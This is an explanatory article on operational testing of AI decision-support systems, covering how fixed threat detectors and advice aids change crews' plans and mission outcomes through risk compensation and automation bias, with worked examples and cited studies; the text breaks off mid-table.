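# How AI decision-support systems change what operators do across a mission, and how to test for it

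## Decision-support systems, missions and operational tests

A decision-support system is software that detects, ranks, predicts or recommends, and leaves the decision to a person. Armed forces and hospitals both use such systems, and many of the newer ones rely on artificial intelligence (AI). The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for operational tests of AI, describes AI as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" towards objectives that people define. Of these, a decision-support system makes only predictions and recommendations. The manual classes a system as autonomous if it has the authority to decide without human intervention.

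In a simple case, a threat detector in a military helicopter picks up radar signals, compares them with patterns it has learned, and sounds a warning with a direction when one resembles a missile launcher's. The pilot then turns, descends, releases flares or flies on. A tool that proposes courses of action is used earlier, in a headquarters. A staff officer enters the objective, the available units, the terrain and what is known about the enemy, and the software returns several plans, often with scores. The commander may pick one, rework it or reject them all. In medicine, a diagnostic aid marks a suspicious patch on a scan or gives a probability of disease, and the doctor decides whether to order a biopsy.

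When any of these tools gives no warning, that can also act as advice, since a pilot who hears no alarm may conclude that nothing is out there. The operator is the person who uses the system, and the crew is the group that carries out the mission with it, whether in a cockpit or a headquarters.

Some AI systems keep learning while people use them. The US Federal Aviation Administration calls these "Learning AI" and calls systems whose models stay fixed during use "Learned AI", according to Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025). Fixed systems are also called non-adaptive.

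A fixed system does not train during a test, so if crews behave differently in the tenth mission than in the first, the model's learning cannot be the reason. A fixed detector will still give different warnings over a different valley, because different signals reach it. Its developer can also replace the model in a software update, after which crews have a new fixed system. The Department of Defense manual notes that training more than once on identical inputs can produce different models. Testers therefore need to know which version flew, and the manual requires them to state in the plan when and how often models train, including during the test.

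### Four levels of result

A tester can assess success at four levels: the model's accuracy, one operator's decision, the crew's task, and the mission. A good result at one level may not lead to a good result at the next, but the levels are easy to confuse because testers may expect that it will. A hypothetical helicopter flight shows how that expectation can be wrong.

Suppose a developer tests a detector on 1,000 recorded signals, of which 100 come from missile launchers and 900 are harmless. The detector flags 90 of the launcher signals and wrongly flags 45 of the harmless ones. Its accuracy, the share of its classifications that are right, is (90 + 855) / 1,000, or 94.5%. Its recall, the share of real threats it finds, is 90%. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are right, is 90 out of 135, or about 67%.

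Suppose a helicopter with this detector is sent to collect a wounded soldier. The crew must reach the soldier within an hour, and the direct flight takes 40 minutes. Along the way the sensors pick up 100 signals, one of them from a launcher. If the detector performs as it did on the recordings, the crew can expect about five false alarms (5% of 99) and a nine in ten chance of being alerted to the launcher. Accuracy is almost unchanged at about 95%, but precision drops to about 15%, only because launchers are much rarer along this route than in the test set.

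The pilot cannot tell the true alarm from the false ones in the seconds available. A 15% chance of a missile justifies turning away, so each decision to turn is sound. The crew also performs its task well. The pilot turns, the co-pilot works out a new route, and they get the aircraft past the launcher undamaged. But each detour adds five minutes, so six add half an hour, and the helicopter reaches the soldier ten minutes too late.

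The mission failed because the crew arrived late, even though the model, the pilot and the crew all did well. A mission can also succeed with a detector that has poor recall, for example on a clear day when someone at the door of the helicopter sees the launcher in time. The late arrival doesn't prove that the detector was a bad purchase, because without it the crew would have flown straight past a launcher and might not have arrived at all. To find out whether it was worth buying, evaluators have to compare whole missions flown with and without it.

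The mission level covers everything from planning to return. Military testers call the chain of events at this level a mission thread. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the Department of Defense's general policy on operational testing, defines a mission thread as a sequence of end-to-end activities and events that achieve a mission. Mission-level behaviour is what a crew decides and does over that whole sequence, including its route and timing, the risk it takes and how it divides the work. The response to a single alarm is a small part of this behaviour.

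Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argue in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testing has concentrated on the performance and reliability of the technical artefact and has left out how it fits in with its operators. The claim appears on a slide that motivates their own research, and it is a diagnosis, not a count of test programmes. Testers do have an incentive to focus on the artefact, because a laboratory can run a model on thousands of recorded signals overnight, while a test flight with a crew yields one mission.

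### Developmental and operational tests

Military buyers divide testing into developmental and operational tests. A developmental test checks the design, such as whether a detector picks up the radar frequencies specified in the contract or whether a pilot can read the display in sunlight. Engineers do much of this work in laboratories and on ranges, where they can hold conditions steady and repeat a trial until they understand a fault. An operational test puts the system into realistic missions with the kind of people who will use it.

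The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 139* defines operational test and evaluation as a field test, "under realistic combat conditions", of weapons, equipment or munitions to determine their effectiveness and suitability "for use in combat by typical military users". The definition also includes evaluating the results, so a field test alone does not meet it.

Testing with typical users is important for software that gives advice. The engineer who built the detector may know that it mistakes a certain weather radar for a launcher and will ignore that alarm, but a pilot from an ordinary squadron won't know this and will turn. A test with the engineer in the seat would therefore overstate how well the software works for ordinary squadrons. The Department of Defense instruction requires trained operators in operational tests, so "typical" does not mean untrained. Test conditions should also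 be realistic, because a pilot who is tired, short of time and listening to two radios has less attention to spare for checking an alarm than the same pilot in a quiet simulator.

The law also separates a system's evaluators from its developers. Section 139 establishes a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. The U.S. Code bars the director from any responsibility for developmental testing beyond giving advice. Each military department has its own operational test agency, which reports directly to the service chief.

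Developmental and operational tests overlap in practice, and for decision support they probably should. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.89* (2020), an earlier instruction on testing, provides for developmental tests in which actual operators run end-to-end scenarios in a controlled environment. Testers use them to collect data on how people and the system work together and to reduce the risk of surprises in the operational test. The department's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for developmental testers, also includes calibrated trust (trust that rises and falls with how well the system performs) and emergent behaviour (effects that arise from the interaction of parts and that no part shows alone) in developmental testing, to avoid costly rework. If a programme finds out only in its operational test that crews make a detour at every alarm, it may have to redesign the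 alarm after building the aircraft's displays around it.

A controlled scenario still cannot replace the operational test, because someone has decided in advance which signals will appear and when, and a crew that senses this may fly to please the tester.

### Effectiveness, suitability and the numbers behind them

The Department of Defense instruction defines operational effectiveness, one of the two verdicts of an operational test, as the degree to which "the unit equipped with the system" can execute and support its required missions. The definition covers environments that are contested (an enemy interferes), congested (other traffic crowds the radio spectrum, for instance) and constrained (regulations limit what forces may use). Because it applies to the equipped unit, a detector's operational effectiveness can't be judged on a bench, only once a squadron flies with it.

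Operational suitability is the degree to which forces can satisfactorily put a system into field use and keep it there. The instruction lists many considerations under this heading, including reliability, availability, maintenance, safety, manpower, training and the human-system interface. A detector that helps crews complete their missions but breaks down every third day would be effective but unsuitable. A detector could still be ineffective if it made its squadron late, even if it ran for months and everybody found it easy to use.

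When a decision-support system changes where crews fly or how long they take, it changes how well the unit carries out its mission, which is a matter of effectiveness. A test team could miss this because the list above places the human-system interface under suitability. The team might only ask pilots whether they could read the display, and the pilot in the example may have had no complaint about it.

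Testers divide their measures in a similar way. A measure of performance describes how well a system or crew performs a particular function, such as the seconds between a radar signal and the alarm, the false alarms per flight hour, or a pilot's reaction time. A measure of effectiveness describes how far the mission achieved its purpose, such as the share of wounded soldiers whom helicopters reach within the hour, or the aircraft lost per hundred missions. The *Realistic Operational Conditions Guidance* from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) lists choosing mission-focused metrics among the things that make a test realistic.

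Measures of performance remain necessary because a measure of effectiveness shows a result but not its cause. A late arrival could come from false alarms, headwinds or a slow take-off. The log of alarms and turns lets an analyst tell these apart.

Neither kind of number is much use without a baseline, which is the same mission done without the system or with the system it replaces. If helicopter crews with the detector reach 70% of the wounded in time, that is a good result if crews without it reach 50%, but a poor one if they reach 85%. The choice of baseline also matters. A new detector may look excellent compared with an old one that gave twice as many false alarms, yet crews using it may still do worse than crews with a map and a good briefing.

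Official practice does not firmly require this comparison. DOT&E wants a baseline evaluation "when appropriate". A statutory note in the U.S. Code provides for a report comparing the tested item with older equipment, but only if comparable equipment exists and the data are available without additional testing. Old records may be enough for a weapon with a known range, but they are a weaker substitute for studying how crews behave. They seldom show which routes a crew considered or why it chose one, and the crews, the enemy and the terrain will all have differed.

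### Integration and teaming

Two terms for the human side of these systems often appear together but mean different things. The first, human systems integration, is work that an organisation does. The Department of Defense defines it as a systems engineering and management effort that covers, among other things, how many people a system needs, what skills and training they must have, how well the design suits them, and whether they can live and work with it safely. Programmes do this work for trucks as well as AI models. Examples include moving a warning light into the pilot's line of sight and working out how many analysts a new headquarters tool needs.

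Human-machine teaming is a relationship between a person and a machine during a task. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which issues guidance on testing AI, set three conditions for it in an April 2024 framework: the person and the machine must pursue the same goal, both affect the current state of the task, and coordinate their actions.

Most advice tools meet these conditions only in part. The helicopter detector serves the crew's goal of staying alive, but it has no information about the wounded soldier or the hour, so it shares at most part of the crew's goal. It affects the flight only through the pilot. Coordination is one-way because the pilot adapts to the alarm but the alarm does not adjust to the pilot's plans. A planning tool comes closer on coordination if it revises its proposals whenever an officer rules out a road or adds a unit, but it still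 does not move troops. The diagnostic aid that only marks a scan meets the conditions less fully than either. If engineers connected the detector to the flare dispenser and let it fire flares by itself, it would meet the second condition, but it would then do more than advise.

A test team that studied human behaviour only in true teams would therefore leave out much of the software that gives advice. The detector delayed the helicopter even though it was not a teammate. Calling a system a teammate would not give testers settled methods either. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says the department's models and measures for teaming between people and autonomous systems are "not yet comprehensive or mature".

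## How a system that never changes can change a mission

A crew that receives a new threat detector will react to its alarms, but it may also plan its next flight differently because it now thinks it can enter areas it used to avoid. The detector's software can stay the same for years while this happens. In its guidebook for developmental testers, the Department of Defense calls machine cognition "generally algorithmic and fixed" but notes that people adapt their approach with experience and judgement.

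### From capability to outcome

Suppose a squadron that collects wounded soldiers can reach them by two routes. One crosses open country, and the other is shorter but crosses a forest where missile launchers can hide. The squadron then receives a detector whose model never changes.

The detector's capability, meaning how well it works in given conditions, depends on the terrain. Over open country it picks up launchers early enough for the pilot to turn away, but trees weaken the signals over the forest, and many warnings there come too late.

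The crew acts on what it believes the detector can do. Pilots rarely have detection rates for each kind of terrain, so they rely on a briefing, some training flights and other crews' stories. If most of the training flights crossed open country, pilots may overestimate how well the detector works over forest.

Based on that belief, they choose a plan, which includes the route, height, departure time and how much risk to accept for a quicker pick-up. A crew that trusts the detector to work over forest may start taking the short route it used to keep for emergencies.

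The plan determines the conditions the crew meets, such as the number of launchers, the length of warnings and the room to turn. The outcome depends on those conditions and on how well the crew and the detector perform in them.

Outcomes then affect what crews believe, though slowly and sometimes in the wrong direction. If a squadron loses 9% of its flights on a route, a crew still has a 39% chance of flying it ten times without harm. A crew that does so will probably think the route is safe.

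### Two routes and one detector

A short formula keeps track of all this:

mission loss = sum over conditions of (share of missions flown in that condition × loss rate there)

Loss here means the share of flights in which an enemy missile brings down the helicopter or forces it to turn back. The detector can lower the loss rates, as its designers want. It can also change the shares, because crews plan differently once they have it. The numbers below are invented.

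| | Loss rate, open route | Loss rate, forest route | Share of flights over forest | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 4% | 10% | 10% | 4.6% |
| Detector, old habits | 2% | 9% | 10% | 2.7% |
| Detector, new habits | 2% | 9% | 60% | 6.2% |

Without the detector, overall loss is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 10%, or 4.6%. If crews get the detector and still fly over the forest one time in ten, loss falls to 2.7%. The fixed-plan effect, which is the change when crews must keep their old plan, is −1.9 percentage points. If crews instead take the forest route in 60% of flights, loss is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 9%, or 6.2%. The plan-change effect, which is the further change when crews may plan as they see fit, is +3.5 points. Overall loss is then 1.6 points higher than it was without the detector.

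The detector lowers the loss rate on both routes, but overall loss goes up, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. An engineer who looked only at the rates for each route would miss this increase and call the detector a success. A commander who looked only at total losses would want to remove the detector, but if crews kept their new habit of flying over the forest 60% of the time, removing it would raise losses further, to 7.6% of flights.

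The crews' plan may have been reasonable given what they believed. On the open route, the detector halves the loss rate from 4% to 2%. A crew that assumed it did the same over the forest would expect a loss rate of 5% there, but the true rate is 9%. At 5%, flying over the forest 60% of the time would give an overall loss rate of 3.8%, still better than the original 4.6%. At the true rates, the squadron does better than before only if it flies over the forest less than about 37% of the time. In this case, telling crews how the detector performs over trees might help more than training the model further.

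A changed plan is not necessarily a fault either. The forest route is shorter, and some of the wounded will live because a helicopter took it. Per 1,000 flights, the new habits lead to 35 more losses than the old habits would have with the same detector. Whether that is too many depends on how many wounded soldiers reach a surgeon in time and how many people are aboard each helicopter. The table gives neither number. A commander who knows both may deliberately choose the forest, which is different from the squadron drifting into the new route without anyone having weighed the added losses. A test can separate the effect of the new system from the effect of the changed plan only if some crews fly the old plan with the new system.

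### Emergence

The Department of Defense defines emergent behaviour as system behaviour that nobody can predict, at least in any obvious way, from understanding the system's components. It also considers the AI software and its user as one system, in which case emergent behaviour means unexpected aspects of their interaction. The squadron's shift to the forest fits this second meaning. Inspecting the detector wouldn't reveal the shift, since the detector doesn't choose routes.

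Under the department's definition, whether an effect is emergent depends on what somebody can predict. A planner who had worked through the table would expect the forest share to rise, so the shift would no longer be emergent, even though just as many helicopters would be lost. Testers may do better to define emergence by its source, the interaction of parts, which stays the same whether or not anybody foresaw the effect.

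Freezing the model therefore removes only one source of change. According to the guidebook's summary of a testing framework from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, emergent behaviour may increase after fielding, as AI systems interact with each other and with their users. The office advises programmes to fund free-play testing and to follow up any emergent behaviour. In free play, participants make their own decisions, and emergent behaviour can come from any of the agents involved. A scripted test that sends every crew over open country would hold the forest share at zero and would not show how crews would choose to use the detector.

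The office also notes that no off-the-shelf measures of emergence exist. For now, testers can mostly do what the department suggests, which is to describe emergent behaviour when it occurs and keep the data for later work on the design and on how forces use the system. The framework groups emergence with trust, reliance and workload, under the stage at which a soldier decides whether to use the system. A test team that took this grouping literally might watch for emergence only while the system was running and miss it in the planning room, where the squadron's crews picked the forest.

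Simulation gives some support to the idea that the combination behaves differently from its parts. Singh and Szajnfarber compared several architectures, meaning ways of combining a person and an AI, in a simulation that counted hits by roadside bombs among its measures of risk. Performance did not stay between the cases they had expected to bound it. An analysis of variance, which checks whether differences between groups are larger than chance would produce, found significant effects of the architecture, the environment and their interaction. When they enlarged the map but kept bomb density and confidence the same, the relative performance of some architectures changed a great deal. A tester who had ranked those architectures on the small map could have chosen the wrong one for the large map. These results show that the interaction matters under the simulation's assumptions, but they are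 weaker evidence about how real crews change their habits over months.

### Why improvements rarely leave the work as it was

John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson, who worked on the design of computer systems, described this pattern in 1992 as a task-artifact cycle. Designers build a tool to suit people's tasks, but using the tool changes those tasks, and the new tasks call for a different tool. In the squadron's case, designers built a detector for flights over open country. With it, crews took on more flights over forest, where they needed a detector that could find launchers under trees. If testers check the detector only against the original requirement, they test it for a job that is no longer most of the squadron's work.

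The psychologist David Woods (2002) makes the same point more bluntly in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*. He criticises the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over part of people's work and improve the results without changing the rest of the system. He considers this belief empirically wrong, because giving a machine a larger role changes people's roles and how they cooperate. Multiplying the detector's new loss rates by the crews' old route shares relies on this belief and gives 2.7%.

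Woods and Dekker (2000), in *Anticipating the effects of technological change*, treat predicting these effects as a task for human factors research, the study of people, technology and their work. In Woods's later summary of the pattern from their article, new capabilities raise demands on people, speed up the work and tie parts of the system more closely together. Clumsy use of the technology adds further complications. Because practitioners must meet the goals, they adapt, sometimes to exploit the new capability and sometimes to work around the complications. The designers had not intended or expected any of this. Most of the time the adaptations work, but where they are incomplete or brittle, a failure occasionally occurs.

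The last part of the pattern matters most for an accident investigation. Because the adaptations usually work, designers and reviewers don't see the complications, and they then blame failures on human error. If a helicopter crashed over the forest, an investigator might well write, correctly, that the pilot chose a dangerous route, but leave out why half the squadron had started choosing the same route after the detector arrived.

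Woods calls this tendency the law of stretched systems, under which "every system is stretched to operate at its capacity". When technology improves a system, people use the improvement to work at a new intensity and tempo. His main illustration comes from Anthony Cordesman and Abraham Wagner's review of the 1991 Gulf War, which found that designers meant much of the equipment to reduce fatigue and simplify tasks, but forces used it to demand more from operators. In their account, effective leaders push every advance to its limit, so almost every gain in ergonomics led to demands that operators do more, faster and in more complex ways. Woods removed the military references from the passage and remarked that it could have come from studies of health care or air traffic control.

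The law is a reason to look at the squadron's headquarters as well as its cockpits. Commanders who know that crews have a detector may order more pick-ups a day, or pick-ups in places they used to rule out. The crews would then fly over the forest because they were ordered to, whatever they believed about the detector.

The law is of limited use for testing because it rests on observations of many workplaces and Woods attaches no number to it. Testers can't use it to work out whether the forest share will go to 20% or 60%. The word "every" is also a strong claim, since Woods himself links the effect to pressure for performance and efficiency, and a squadron under little pressure might keep the extra safety. Road traffic studies are better evidence of how often people use up an improvement, and how much of it they use, because researchers have counted crashes with and without a safety measure.

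### Risk compensation and the Munich taxis

Risk compensation is the idea that people take more risk when they feel better protected. A driver with better brakes goes faster or brakes later, and some of the added safety disappears. In its strict form, called risk homeostasis theory, people adjust their behaviour to return to a level of risk they accept, so a safety measure has no lasting effect on accidents unless it changes that level.

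The strict theory predicts that if the squadron's crews accept a loss of 4.6% and know the true rates, they will increase their flights over the forest until loss is back at 4.6%, which happens at a forest share of about 37%. They would not go on to 60%. Explaining an overshoot like the one in the example requires a further assumption, such as that crews overrate the detector or that headquarters wants more flights.

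The British statistician R. J. Smeed had doubts about such exact cancelling in 1949. He thought it likely that better roads would nearly always tempt motorists to drive faster, but saw no reason why this should produce the same number of accidents every time. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, quotes him and turns the question into a formula:

actual safety change = (1 + f) × safety change expected if nobody alters their behaviour

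The feedback parameter f describes how road users respond. At f = 0 they don't change their behaviour, and the measure works as engineers calculated. Between 0 and −1 they cancel part of the benefit. At −1 they cancel all of it, and below −1 the measure makes things worse. The squadron expected a gain of 1.9 points and its new plans took away 3.5, so its f is −3.5 / 1.9, or about −1.8.

Evans collected studies that fall almost everywhere along this scale. Side beams inside car doors should have an f very close to zero, because most drivers don't know they are there. Drivers do notice seat belts, but he estimates that f for seat belt laws is between −0.1 and 0.2. The evidence, he argues, rules out anything near −1, which is a serious problem for any theory that people always trade protection for risk.

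Other measures lose much of their benefit. In an experiment by Evans and Robert Herman on private roads, drivers in a stationary car decided when it was too late to cross in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters could restrict the stationary car's acceleration. Full acceleration gave drivers 0.50 seconds more to spare, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, giving up about three quarters of the added margin.

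The Israeli traffic signals in Evans's collection come closest to decision support. The green light blinked for its last two or three seconds to warn drivers that yellow was coming, and left them to decide whether to stop. Shalom Hakkert and David Mahalel compared junctions before and after the change and concluded that crashes had increased. Evans suspects that drivers used the warning to get across before red, and that some of them then changed their minds and braked in front of the car behind. If he is right, the harm came from drivers using an accurate warning to get through faster, although its designers had meant it to improve safety.

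The best-known test of risk compensation took place in Munich. Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels turning under hard braking, so the driver can still steer, and on test tracks they generally shortened stopping distances. One German analysis of past crashes predicted that fitting them to every car could reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15%. Aschenbrenner and Biehl's *Improved safety through improved technical measures?* tested the strict theory's prediction that drivers would become less cautious and cancel the benefit.

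Researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with and without anti-lock brakes, and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. Random assignment mattered because drivers who choose a safety feature may differ from those who don't. German insurers had found that cars with anti-lock brakes tended to have more crashes than similar cars without them, possibly because riskier drivers bought cars with the brakes.

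Some types of crash became less common with the new brakes and others more common, but the total number did not change. Drivers seemed to take less care on snow and ice than the brakes justified. Aschenbrenner and Biehl also studied acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. They identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

Evans argues that the brakes probably reduced total harm even though the number of crashes did not change, because the crashes they seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented. The reduction was probably smaller than engineers had expected, which puts f between 0 and −1 on his scale. He therefore does not take the unchanged total as confirming the strict theory. He also notes that no study can show that a measure has no effect, only that the effect is smaller than some amount, so an unchanged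 crash count may hide a small gain or loss.

Another objection comes from TRL, a British transport research laboratory, which found an increase in accidents among older men and among women who drove cars with anti-lock brakes. It concluded that something about the design kept many drivers from getting the benefit, even when they knew how the brakes worked. One explanation it offered was that younger men are physically better able to operate them. If so, the brakes gave these other drivers less capability than test-track results had indicated, and bolder driving does not explain all of the benefit missing from crash statistics.

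The same doubt applies when a decision aid fails to improve missions. Crews may have changed their plans, or the aid may work badly when ordinary crews use it. Aschenbrenner and Biehl learned more than a crash count could show because they also examined how people drove, although they did so some years after counting the accidents. The squadron's equivalent is a record of the routes that crews considered and chose.

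Evans would drop the term "risk compensation". It names a mechanism before anyone has shown that it is at work, and it suggests that people only give back part of a benefit. He prefers "human behavior feedback", which covers responses in either direction. "Plan-change effect" is neutral in the same way. A crew may fly over the forest because it feels safe, because headquarters ordered more pick-ups, or because it has worked out that the shorter route saves lives, and the effect on losses will be the same.

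Nobody has a reliable rule for predicting which safety measures will change behaviour. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), a study of taxi drivers, began by noting that researchers knew little about which characteristics of a measure matter. Given the side beams, whether people notice the measure must be part of the answer, but drivers notice seat belts too and hardly respond to them. This is perhaps because a belt helps only once a crash has begun, while better brakes or faster acceleration let a driver do something new on an ordinary trip. A threat detector is like better brakes because it gives a crew a reason to try a route before anything has gone wrong.

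## How operators accept, check and reject advice

During a flight, a crew has to decide whether to believe each alarm from its detector, and what to conclude when there is none. A pilot who turns away from a harmless weather radar because the detector flagged it makes an error of commission, which means following wrong advice without checking it or despite other evidence. An error of omission is missing something because the system did not flag it, as when a pilot flies towards a launcher in plain view because the detector gave no warning.

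Both errors can be signs of automation bias, which means giving a system's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. But neither error proves bias. If the pilot had no other evidence and the detector was usually right, turning away was a sound decision even though it turned out to be wrong. To show bias, a researcher has to give operators other evidence and see whether they use it.

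Operators need to check alarms and silence differently. An alarm points to something specific, so the pilot can look in that direction or ask the co-pilot. When there is no alarm, the only protection against a missed launcher is to keep looking out. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link incorrect advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency, and examine the first failure after operators have got used to an aid that works. An operator can handle alarms badly and silence well, or the reverse. A pilot might also ignore alarms after a week of false ones and still assume that no alarm means no launcher.

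### Faulty prompts in the simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

Eighty undergraduates each completed eight flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges never were, so students could check the aid by looking at them. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, gave no prompt for six and gave a wrong directive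 for six.

The aid helped over all 100 events, but students who had it missed 41% of the events for which it gave no prompt, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong directives, and only one of them followed none.

| Type of event | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt | 83.0 | 71.9 |
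| 6 with no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong directive | 2.1 | about 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The figure of 6.0 is the total minus the other two. The abstract of the 1999 article stresses that people without the aid did better. They did better on the events where the aid failed, but not overall.

The table also allows a rough estimate of how often an aid can be wrong before it does more harm than good. Each correct prompt added about 0.13 correct responses, and each faulty one removed about 0.52, four times as many. At those rates, the aid would stop helping once its prompts were faulty in about one event in five. This assumes that students would treat a worse aid in the same way and that all mistakes are equally serious, which they rarely are when missiles are involved.

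A machine that carried out every directive from the aid would have scored 88. The students, who were in charge and had perfect gauges, scored 88.7. They responded correctly to some of the events where the aid failed, but made enough mistakes on the other events to cancel nearly all of that benefit.

In a similar situation, professional pilots acted on a false alert despite their experience. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators, but nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

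Pilots' memories of such decisions can also be unreliable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that, when pilots explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. A test team that relied on interviews might therefore record a check that the pilot never made.

Air traffic controllers also did worse with a flawed aid. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand, but their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect. Performance tended to be worse when the automation missed conflicts than when it raised false alarms, though this trend was marginal. The controllers felt more confident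 about managing alone when the automation was imperfect than when it was reliable, so they seem to have noticed that it was worse, but their performance still fell.

### Sensitivity and the threshold for acting

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates sensitivity from threshold, which a count of errors mixes together. Sensitivity is how well an operator can tell a hostile contact from a harmless one, and the threshold is how much evidence the operator wants before acting.

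In the standard version, each contact gives the operator an impression of a certain strength. Impressions of harmless contacts vary around 0 and those of hostile contacts around a higher value called d′ (d-prime), in both cases along a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The operator acts if the impression is stronger than the threshold. An analyst can calculate sensitivity from two rates:

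d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of hostile contacts the operator acts on, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless contacts they act on. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

Suppose a gunner without an aid fires at 69% of hostile contacts and 31% of harmless ones. The z-scores of these rates are 0.5 and −0.5, so sensitivity (d′), the difference between them, is 1. The gunner then receives an aid that analyses the camera picture the gunner already sees. The aid adds no new evidence but makes the gunner readier to fire, and the rates rise to 84% and 50%. The hit rate is 15 percentage points higher, which looks like an improvement if only hits are counted. But d′ is still 1, because the gunner fires more often without being any better at telling hostile contacts from harmless ones.

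Expectation alone can have an effect like this. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of a Canadian military research project, describes an experiment in which 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether to engage the soldiers they met. Before some blocks of trials, they read a warning of a general threat. In those blocks, they reported more hostile contacts but were not significantly better at recognising real ones. They also mistook more friends and neutrals for enemies, though this effect was marginal. Stronger cues on the targets helped the reservists recognise enemies. An aid may help in the same way if it gives operators evidence they lacked, but it may have the same effect as the warning if it only makes them expect a threat.

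A low threshold is not a mistake in itself. If P is the probability that a contact is hostile, acting is worthwhile when

P × cost of missing a hostile contact > (1 − P) × cost of acting needlessly

A helicopter crew can turn away from a contact that is probably harmless, because a detour takes minutes and a missile may destroy the aircraft. The same probability of a threat would not justify firing at the contact. To make either decision, the crew needs to know how likely the contact is to be hostile, and they can't get that from the aid's accuracy alone.

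### The same aid in different missions

As with the helicopter's detector, the share of an aid's alarms that are right depends on how common threats are. An aid might flag 90% of hostile contacts and 10% of harmless ones. If 5% of contacts are hostile, then out of 1,000 contacts the aid flags 45 of the 50 hostile ones and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 45 of its 140 alarms are right, which is about 32%, not 90%.

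The aid's silence is much more dependable in this mission. It leaves 860 contacts unflagged, and only five of them are hostile. Both figures would change if hostile contacts were more common, even with the same aid.

| Share of contacts that are hostile | Alarms that are right | Silences that hide a hostile contact |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |

These numbers are quick to work out using odds. An alarm multiplies the odds that a contact is hostile by nine (90% divided by 10%), and silence divides them by nine. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. An alarm raises them to 9 to 19, which is 32%, and silence lowers them to 1 to 171.

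On a quiet patrol, then, operators should check alarms where they can and may largely rely on the aid when it flags nothing. In an assault where half the contacts are hostile, they should believe most alarms but keep searching when the aid flags nothing. Habits learned on patrols would therefore be wrong for the assault. The squadron that moved its flights to the forest faces the same problem. If launchers are more common there, its crews should trust alarms more and be less reassured when there are none, even if trees do not weaken the detector.

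As the table shows, operators should trust the system's alarms more and its silence less as hostile contacts become more common. "I trust this system" is therefore too crude a description of calibrated trust, which has to follow the system's performance.

Whether operators should act on an alarm also depends on the harm each kind of error would do. When 32% of flagged contacts are hostile, acting on an alarm is justified if missing a hostile contact would be more than about 2.1 times as harmful as acting needlessly. A five-minute detour meets that condition. If operators fired on every flagged contact, 68% of their targets would be harmless.

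Wang, Jamieson and Hollands used this reasoning to study combat identification, in work that Bryant summarises. In the aid they studied, a device on a soldier's rifle sends a laser query to a transponder on another soldier's helmet. A reply identifies a friend, but no reply may mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder does not work. The researchers calculated the best threshold for firing from the share of hostile targets and the value of each outcome, and compared it with the threshold participants used. The gap between the two shows whether people rely on the aid too much or too little, which counting how often they agree with it cannot show.

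Participants struggled to estimate how reliable the aid was. Those who believed it was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but the direct link between belief and reliance was not strong. When the researchers told participants the aid's true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate.

These results came from simulations, but soldiers have also used such an aid in live fire. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry*, twelve military police soldiers wearing goggles that restricted their sight fired rifles with an identification system that was right 100% or 60% of the time. Both the goggles and the system's reliability had significant effects. Twelve people are too few to show how much soldiers differ from one another.

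### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Signal detection works best when operators make many similar decisions and researchers can put a value on each outcome. Two simpler measures need only a record of each operator's answer before and after seeing the advice. The first is how often operators who start with a wrong answer switch when the advice is correct. The second is how often operators who start with the right answer keep it when the advice is wrong. An operator who always follows the advice scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and one who never follows it scores the reverse.

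Suppose analysts have to label 100 images as hostile or harmless. They get 70 right on their own, and the aid gets 80 right, with mistakes unrelated to theirs. On 24 images the analysts are wrong and the aid is right, and on 14 the reverse is true. The analysts and the aid agree on the rest, and there the analysts keep their answers. The table compares two invented teams with an analyst who always follows the aid and one who never does.

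| | Switches to correct advice | Keeps right answer against wrong advice | Final score, aid 80% right | Final score, aid 60% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting team | 75% | 40% | 79.6 | 66.7 |
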